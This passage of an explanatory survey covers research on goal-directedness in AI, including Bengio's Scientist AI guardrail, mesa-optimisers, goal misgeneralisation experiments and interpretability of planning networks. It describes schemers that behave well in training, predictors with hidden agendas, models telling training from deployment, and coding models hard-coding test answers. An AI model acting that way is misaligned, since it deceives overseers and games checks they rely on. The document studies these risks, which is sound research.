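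Drexler also applied this to AI research. One service might propose a new design for a neural network, another might train it and a third might look for faults. Together they could produce better services, including services that build other services, without any of them pursuing the long-term growth of the whole. For a large project such as a new railway, some services could draw up competing plans and others could criticise them, and people would choose between the plans.

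These services still have training objectives, and many represent a goal while they work. A route planner, for example, has to represent the destination. Drexler's proposal limits the time span and scope of such goals, so the planner would not try to reduce next year's traffic to make its routes faster.

Some successful systems fit this pattern. Bengio and colleagues cite programs that predict protein shapes as the best-known case of AI advancing science without being an agent. But a company could connect several bounded services, one that sets targets, another that plans and a third that acts, into a system that pursues a goal for years. Drexler doesn't deny this. A comment on a discussion forum, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

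### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without acting in it. They say that an agent needs intelligence, means of acting and goal-directedness, each of which is a matter of degree. Their design aims for a great deal of intelligence, very limited means of acting and no goals, not even bounded ones.

It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and weighs them by how simple they are and how well they explain the data. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories. In simplified form, the probability of an answer Y to a question X, given data D, is

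$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

where T stands for each theory in turn. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will collapse under a lorry. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the bridge is sound and has a 0.1% chance of collapsing. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that it has a hidden crack and a 30% chance of collapsing. The answer is about 3%, thirty times what the more likely theory gives by itself. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a *guardrail* for other AI systems, which would block any action whose risk exceeded a set threshold.

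Scientist AI would also treat human writing differently than an ordinary language model does. If many people write that a certain pill cures baldness, a model that imitates text learns to write this too. Scientist AI would record only that people wrote it, and then consider possible causes, such as that the pill works or that the writers are selling it.

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another. By that standard, a chess program has a goal, but a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not. They would, however, ascribe a preference to a classifier that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another. A cancer test that gives a missed tumour twice the weight of a false alarm might then count as goal-directed, although it represents no outcome that it acts to bring about. Their definition is broader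 than one that requires a represented goal, so ruling out goals in their sense should also rule out some harmless systems.

### How a goal might get back in

Predictions can change what they predict. If depositors trust an AI and it announces that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to give, and a system with a hidden preference could choose the outcome it prefers. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. A second copy of the system could then judge whether releasing that answer would do harm.

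They also want each query to start afresh, with no memory in which a goal could persist. They argue that a hidden agenda would make a theory longer, and in this system ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. A hidden agenda would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. They admit that this threat needs more research. The argument depends on training coming close to the ideal, but a real network only approximates the correct probabilities, and a goal might remain because of the errors.

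Experiments are a harder case. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system suggest the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty most, and that people carry them out. The system would then be predicting the results of several possible actions and favouring some because of what they would achieve, which is close to planning. Reducing uncertainty then looks like a narrow goal. Bengio and colleagues recognise the related danger that the system might favour an experiment that tampers with its sources of information, and they propose excluding such experiments.

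Bengio founded a non-profit organisation in Montreal, LawZero, to develop the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out its formal argument, and LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) summarises it. The main condition is *consequence invariance*: training never rewards the system for what its answers cause. To do serious harm, the system would have to coordinate false answers across many questions. Training would not encourage this and would penalise the inaccuracy. LawZero says that the argument rests on assumptions and covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest errors or larger agents built around the predictor.

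LawZero has so far published more theory than tests. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff and no settled product, and its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as one researchers were still building.

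In one experiment on LawZero's list of research, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence was affected. The models tested, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This might matter for safety if models can detect similar disturbances that engineers use in training, and so distinguish training from ordinary use. But the experiment doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would work.

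### Predictors in loops, and tools against agents

A simple program can turn a predictor into an agent. Suppose a program queries Scientist AI about what a skilled trader would do next to make as much money as possible, places the order described in the answer, adds the result to the query and repeats the process. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The predictor needn't have acquired a goal, since the goal is in the query, but the trades are the same as if it had.

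Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. This protects people only as long as whoever runs the system leaves the check in place. They therefore say that technical measures aren't enough, and also call for laws and international treaties.

Someone could also create an agent without meaning to. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes asking an AI for the best plan to reach a goal using its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most useful, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. The argument applies to a system that searches for the most effective plan. A system that only estimates the probability of events would not offer such a plan unprompted, but Bengio and colleagues concede that the danger can return when a user asks their system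 of this kind for plans.

Even if AI tools can be kept from becoming agents, companies may prefer agents. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be worth more because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also argues that they will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and can learn to make these choices better. For example, a medical system that can order the scan that would settle a diagnosis will learn more than one that only interprets the scans it receives.

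The economic half of this argument has held up well. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the leading companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online essay, says that AI labs are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it. Drexler can accept this, since his scheme allows for agents as one kind of service and he denies only that every advanced capability has to come from an agent. LawZero's predictor doesn't need to outsell agents either, if companies use it to check them.

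The claim about intelligence is a bigger problem for LawZero, because Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. If agents learn faster by choosing their own experiments, a predictor that does not choose its own data will fall behind them. It might keep up by training on the results of experiments that agents have already run, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

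## How goals can arise in training

A programmer who builds a planner chooses its goal and where to store it, but an engineer who trains a neural network chooses only the training objective and may not know afterwards whether the network represents any goal.

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which start out random. During training, the network produces an output, the training objective gives that output a score, and a learning algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that should raise the score. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the change after an action is

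$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, R is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely after observation o. Suppose a game-playing network has a single weight, which starts at 0 and gives it a 50% chance of running right. It runs right and picks up a coin worth 10 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.5, and the chance of running right next time is about 62%. The 10 appears only in the formula, and the network doesn't have to receive it as an input.

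After millions of such changes, the network contains whatever procedure scored well. This may be a set of learned reactions, such as running right and jumping when something is in the way, or a planner that represents the coin and works out how to reach it. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both procedures can earn the same reward. Which one training produces then depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn.

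### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what would happen if training produced a planner. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. An image classifier usually isn't one either, because the learning algorithm searched for weights that make few errors and the finished classifier just labels pictures.

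Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a *mesa-optimiser* if it is itself an optimiser. Their "base objective" is the training objective, and their "behavioural objective" is an attributed goal. The "mesa-objective" is the objective the network uses in its own search, so it is a represented goal.

The goal a network learns can differ from the one it was trained for without anyone noticing during training. Suppose a network learns to find the door in a maze, and every door it meets is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things. If the doors are then painted blue and other objects in the maze are red, a network that looks for red things will skilfully find its way to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, although people have goals of their own and some decide not to have children.

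In 2019 nobody had an example of a mesa-optimiser that had arisen by itself and acted in an environment. Hubinger and colleagues also said it was unclear whether a system needs internal search to pursue something coherently, or whether search is enough to make it do so. A robot that heads for a stored destination without comparing routes has a represented goal but would not meet their definition of an optimiser.

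### Does the reward become the goal?

Bengio expects a sufficiently advanced AI to want its reward, just as his bear cub wanted the fish its trainer used as a reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had argued against this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If engineers rewarded an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimiser would take the reward and skip the pizza. Turner thinks the kind of training described by the formula above will not usually produce such agents, because the reward only determines how much the weights change. It strengthens whatever led the agent to the pizza, which may be a tendency to seek pizza.

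The formula supports part of this argument, because it shows that a trained agent need not represent its reward. But an agent that predicted its reward and acted to increase it would also score well, so training would strengthen that tendency as well. Turner's claim is therefore about which procedures training is likely to produce, and he limits it to methods that adjust a policy directly. Critics have pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches future positions for a win, which is also what its training rewards.

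Language models that write code sometimes hard-code the answers to the tests, which earns reward without solving the problem. Turner argues that such a model has found an unintended solution and isn't seeking the score for its own sake. But his definition of a reward optimiser doesn't require the agent to represent reward, and a model that reliably cheats when an honest solution would earn less comes close to meeting that definition.

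Turner and Quintin Pope developed a related view, *shard theory*, the same year. They think training gives a network many drives, each active only in certain contexts, rather than one overall goal. If a baby reaches for juice and enjoys it, the experience strengthens whatever made her reach, and the sight of juice comes to trigger that drive. Other drives form around other rewards. Each may involve a representation of an outcome, but no single outcome determines everything she does.

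Pope went further with Nora Belrose in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a reply to the worry that AIs will become *schemers*, which behave well in training in order to pursue some other aim later. One argument for this is that a schemer could have any of a huge number of final goals, whereas few goals would make an AI honestly well behaved. Belrose and Pope answer that trained networks usually generalise, although the same reasoning would predict that they memorise their training data and fail on anything new, since far more settings of the weights do that than generalise well.

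They also doubt that an AI has an inner goal separate from its behaviour. In their view, observers attribute a goal to the behaviour afterwards. The comparison with memorisation is a good reply to an argument that relies on counting alone. But whether networks contain represented goals is an empirical question, and researchers have since studied it in several small networks.

### The coin at the end of the level

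The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and picks up a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on many different levels, always with the coin beside a wall at the right-hand end. The network earned 10 points for getting the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the network still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

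It still picked up the coin fairly often, because the coin was often in its way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a network that had learned in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only be because the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues describe this as *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. But the CoinRun network may have had no goal. It may have learned only to react to the present screen by running right and jumping over things, which would produce the same behaviour without any internal state that stands for the end of the level. Moving the coin shows that the network wasn't aiming at the coin, but it doesn't show whether the network had a goal of reaching the right-hand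 end or only a habit of running right, since either would make it run past the coin.

Another of their tests is evidence for the habit. They changed the end wall so that the player could walk through it. A network trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. A stronger test would be a level where the player can reach the right-hand end only by first going a long way left, since a network that represented the end as its destination would take the detour.

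During training, the network also had a *critic*, a part that predicts future reward and helps to adjust the policy. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. So although coins were the only source of reward in training, the critic had learned to assign high value to a place, while the policy kept moving the agent in one direction.

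Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a goal. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze that changed each time. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. It had to find a new route through each maze, which is harder to do with a fixed set of turns.

In a third game, the network earned reward by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the network went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

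More varied training largely prevented the error in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the network much more likely to go for the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that if the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the network learned to find it anywhere. Both results fit Belrose and Pope's optimism about how networks generalise, but they are less reassuring when engineers don't know which feature of the training levels they forgot to vary.

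Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. To show that, one has to look inside the network.

### Changing the goal from inside

When a programmer replaces the stored target of a search program, the program works out a new plan and reaches the new target. Researchers can test in the same way whether a trained network has a represented goal. They first find an internal state that seems to stand for an outcome, and then alter it. If the state is a goal, the network should start pursuing the new outcome by means that the researchers did not specify. If the alteration changes only the next move, the state may be just a motor command.

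Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer, Turner and colleagues did something close to this in 2023 with one of the maze networks. During training, the cheese had always been in an area at the upper right. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how near the cheese was. The researchers found eleven channels (grids of internal activity laid out like the maze) that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in these channels, they could often send the mouse towards a place they chose, and it found its own way through the corridors. This suggests that the network had a represented goal. The results also support shard theory, because the pull of the cheese competed with the pull of the corner, and editing the channels gave only partial control.

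### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving them a world model or a planning procedure. The networks solved more levels when they had extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that they were planning.

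Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined one such network using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

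They then tried to change the plan. They designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers altered its activity to represent the short route as unused and the long route as the way to start. When they did this at the network's last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of attempts for the player and 80.6% for the box. Alterations of similar size that used random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

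So the network used the information it contained about its future moves. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had found that a network of the same design contained plans that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. That network also walked in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more time to compute.

A further study explains how such a plan forms. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the network's 96 channels held planned moves. Activity in a "push right" channel at a certain square means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops in these stages:

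1. Activity appears next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It spreads square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet.
3. If a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for another path.
4. If two paths for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. They also got the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board by strengthening the connections that extend a path.

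The researchers conclude that this network is a real mesa-optimiser and that its learned objective differs from the reward. Training took off 0.1 points for each step, but the activity in the channels doesn't measure path length. The network usually takes the shorter path because it connects first. The researchers exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

This is good evidence of planning, but weaker evidence of goals. In the experiments by Bush and colleagues, the altered network still put every box on a target, so it reached the same outcome by a different route. The channels that mark the targets are a better candidate for a represented goal, since the network builds its plan backwards from them. If someone altered those channels to mark an empty square as a target, and the network worked out how to push a box there, it would pass the full test.

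### Two chess networks

Most strong chess programs search through thousands of continuations before each move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could play without this search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

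The model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, but only 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Very few of the positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

The network sometimes drifted into a draw when it was winning easily. Several moves might then have nearly the same predicted chance of success, and the network had no memory of the line it had been following, so it could start towards one checkmate and then switch to another. It carried no plan or intention from one move to the next, although an observer would say that it wanted to win.

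Ruoss and colleagues gave this network no search procedure, but it may have learned to look ahead while rating a single move. If so, it has done more than refine stored values. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of such look-ahead in another network, from the program Leela Chess Zero. They tested it without the search that Leela normally combines it with.

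Researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not, so look-ahead was likely to matter. They then changed a small detail of each position, such as one piece, and copied the activity at one square from the changed position into the network while it processed the original. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, turned out to be unusually important. Replacing the activity there lowered the odds of the right first move by as much as a fall in its probability from 50% to 13% would. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the equivalent fall was from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

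The two findings are compatible, because one is about how a network plays and the other is about what happens inside it. Both networks learned from the results of searches. Ruoss and colleagues used searches by Stockfish, while Leela's network learned from searches Leela ran in games against itself. A network may have to reproduce part of the search to imitate such results well. The experiments on Leela followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they don't show that the network compares several lines, as a planner would.

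A follow-up found that looking ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the right move appeared at an intermediate layer, but the network ended up choosing another. The usual signs of look-ahead were present in these cases too. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. Yet the part of the network that predicts the result rated the right move higher in 97% of them.

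Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they altered the network's activity to weaken that preference, it found 71.7% of the lost solutions. A general tendency towards caution can therefore override a represented checkmate, much as the tendency to go to the corner sometimes overrode the cheese. Such networks still play very well. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a more recent Leela network, BT4, won all five games against a person rated above 2,100, again without search.

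### Rhymes and language agents

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one token at a time, can look for a rhyme before it starts a line of verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Internal features that represent "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

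When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they put in features for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although this spoiled the rhyme. This comes close to passing the full test, since the researchers changed only the last word and the model found new words to lead up to it. But the goal is small and lasts for a single line. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt the researchers examined.

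Training a model to predict text can lead it to plan. Poets choose the middle of a line with its ending in mind, so a model that guesses the ending can better predict the words before it.

A model can also represent something useful without acting on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models find their way across a small grid. At each step a model saw only the neighbouring cells and could remember the ones it had already seen. The models often went back and forth between the same cells. A probe could usually identify the best move from their activity. In 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

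One reason may be that the direction in a network's activity that best reveals a value differs from the one that changes its behaviour. When Luo and colleagues pushed the activity along the probe's direction, the choices changed little and inconsistently. They then measured how the activity changes naturally when an action becomes better or worse, for example when a free cell becomes blocked. Pushing the activity in that direction worked more reliably. In a simulated web shop, it raised one model's average score from 0.358 to 0.452 on a scale of 0 to 1. All three models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may make better use of what they represent.

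## How goal-directedness is measured

A model can represent the best move and still make another, so finding something like a goal inside a system doesn't prove that the system pursues it. Researchers have therefore also tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour, by comparing what a system does with what a simple mechanism would do, what the same system does in changed circumstances, what random choice would produce, and the best the system could do.

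### A goal or a mechanism?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records what a system perceives and does, then compares two explanations. The system may be a *device*, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, or an *agent*, which usually takes the best action for reaching some goal. If she starts by thinking these equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

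$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or many possible devices. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's rule could depend only on what was in front of the triangle and on its last move, which still allowed about 280 trillion rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and made mistakes at some fixed rate.

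| What the triangle did | Better explanation | How many times more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Almost 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

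The clumsy route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon it led to was hard to reach by accident. The random moves were rated 92% likely to come from a device rather than a goal-directed system, although neither explanation predicted them well. A high probability for one explanation may only mean that the other fits worse.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for a different one. The observer strongly favoured the agent explanation if she allowed for changes of goal, but favoured the device explanation if she assumed a single goal throughout.

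She also has to restrict what counts as a device. If any computer program counts, then so does a planner with a goal written into it, and the two explanations become hard to tell apart. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating when it is cold" and the goal description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their clearest example of an attributed goal is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move without searching. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well.

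### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would have behaved differently had its actions affected the world differently. The paper argues that it isn't enough to look at what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as if someone had put it there on purpose, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

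In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time. The two chances swap, so the mouse should now try to go left. The experimenter gives it many trials to learn this. If it switches, its choice depends on what its moves do.

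The experimenter can also find out whether the mouse wants to be on the right-hand square or only goes there for the cheese. She makes the cheese equally likely to arrive wherever the mouse ends up, then changes the ice again. A mouse that wants only cheese now has no reason to respond to the change, but one that likes the right-hand square still does.

This resembles contingency degradation, in which pressing a lever no longer affects whether a rat gets food. However, experimenters look for habits that persist after the change, while Kenton and colleagues look at behaviour once learning has settled. By then, a rat that only adjusts stored values will also have changed its behaviour. Their test therefore detects sensitivity to consequences but doesn't distinguish a planner from a slow learner of habits.

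It also has an odd result for systems that don't learn. The thermostat that went on cooling a cold house doesn't count as an agent. But the thermostat and its design process together do, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between a trained policy whose weights no longer change and the training process that produced it. They think this is informative, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Language models are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed in use, but a user can describe a change in the prompt and see whether the model's choices change.

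The test is useful for checking a system's design. Some researchers had suggested that a recommendation system should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on how engineers build the model. If they fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and so the recommendations. The system would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

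The proof that the method correctly identifies every agent depends on two strong assumptions, that the agents respond perfectly to each change and that the experimenter can alter every causal link at will. She can do this in a small simulation, but hardly with a person or a commercial AI system.

### How well a goal predicts choices

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues score how goal-directed a system is, rather than classifying it as goal-directed or not. The observer specifies which choices to examine and a utility function U that the system might be optimising. The more U helps to predict the choices, the higher the score.

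A system can pursue a goal without being very good at it, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. For a single choice, the predicted probability of option d in situation s is

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

With β at 0, all options are equally likely. As β rises, the system more often picks the option with the highest expected utility. The observer finds the β that best predicts the actual choices and compares its predictions with random guessing among the n options:

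$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here D is the system's choice and S is the situation it faces. MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, so called because each prediction rests on as few assumptions as possible beyond a level of success.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives 80% to going towards the cheese, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Giving each side 50% yields −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. For the mouse that scores 0.19, twenty choices would typically be about 47 times more likely if it was after the cheese than if it was choosing at random.

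The score doesn't change if the observer measures utility in different units, and it is zero if the system can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead. The maximum score rises with the number of choices and options, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

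If the observer doesn't know the utility function, she can try a set of them and keep the one that predicts best. She has to choose this set carefully. If it includes functions like the one that gives a robot maximum utility for twitching exactly as it does, any system that follows a fixed rule will get the highest score for goal-directedness.

A bigger limitation is that the score compares behaviour only with random choice, not with simple mechanisms. A mouse with only a reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would get the maximum score. The score therefore measures a goal that an observer attributes to the system, not necessarily one the system has.

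### Separating effort from ability

A robot that fails to reach a target may be unable to get there, or it may not be trying very hard. Ordinary performance scores don't distinguish between the two. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a common navigation score that divides the length of the shortest possible route by the length of the route the robot took, and counts failures as zero. A robot that takes 20 steps when 10 would be enough scores 0.5, whether it misread the map or got distracted.

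Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{attainable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where R is average performance on a task. "Attainable" means the best that a system with these particular abilities could do. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing the blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's own abilities would allow 17 cm, and it achieves 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A perfect builder might reach 17.5 cm, but the model loses nothing for mistakes it can't avoid.

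Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately to find out what is attainable. In the tower task, a model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by adding similar errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is the height the model would reach if it measured as carefully as it did in the single-block test.

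They used four tasks, with three to five blocks:

- measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them
- given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible
- build two such towers step by step, while the program replaces 20% of the actions with random ones and adds irrelevant text from Wikipedia to 20% of its replies
- do the same without knowing the heights in advance

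Eight models were tested in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their abilities. The shortfall was clearest when the models had to measure the blocks themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close to a full score on these tasks that the difference might be due to chance.

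Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build.

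The length of the conversation doesn't seem to explain why the Gemini models did worse on the whole task, even though models often do worse when they have more text to keep track of. They generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and that order mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

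Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, but they remained well short of what it could achieve. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The second prompt is a little like outcome devaluation, because it lowers the stated value of the outcome before the model acts. The decline is hard to interpret, though, because a model that imitates people might just be imitating a bored person.

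A low score has several possible explanations. Companies often train models to keep answers short, which may lead a model to stop measuring early. A model may also fail to work out how the parts of a task fit together, although Everitt and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models nearly always identified the right approach. The score can also be too high, because researchers will underestimate what a model could attain if it doesn't use its full ability on the separate tests either.

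All eight models are now well behind the leading ones. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the program's replies. The results show that a language model may not fully use its abilities, but they are a poor guide to how fully current models do so.

### Reading behaviour and internal states together

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of a model's behaviour with readings of its internal activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid towards a marked square. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before each move.

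The model made fewer good moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the destination, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the grid.

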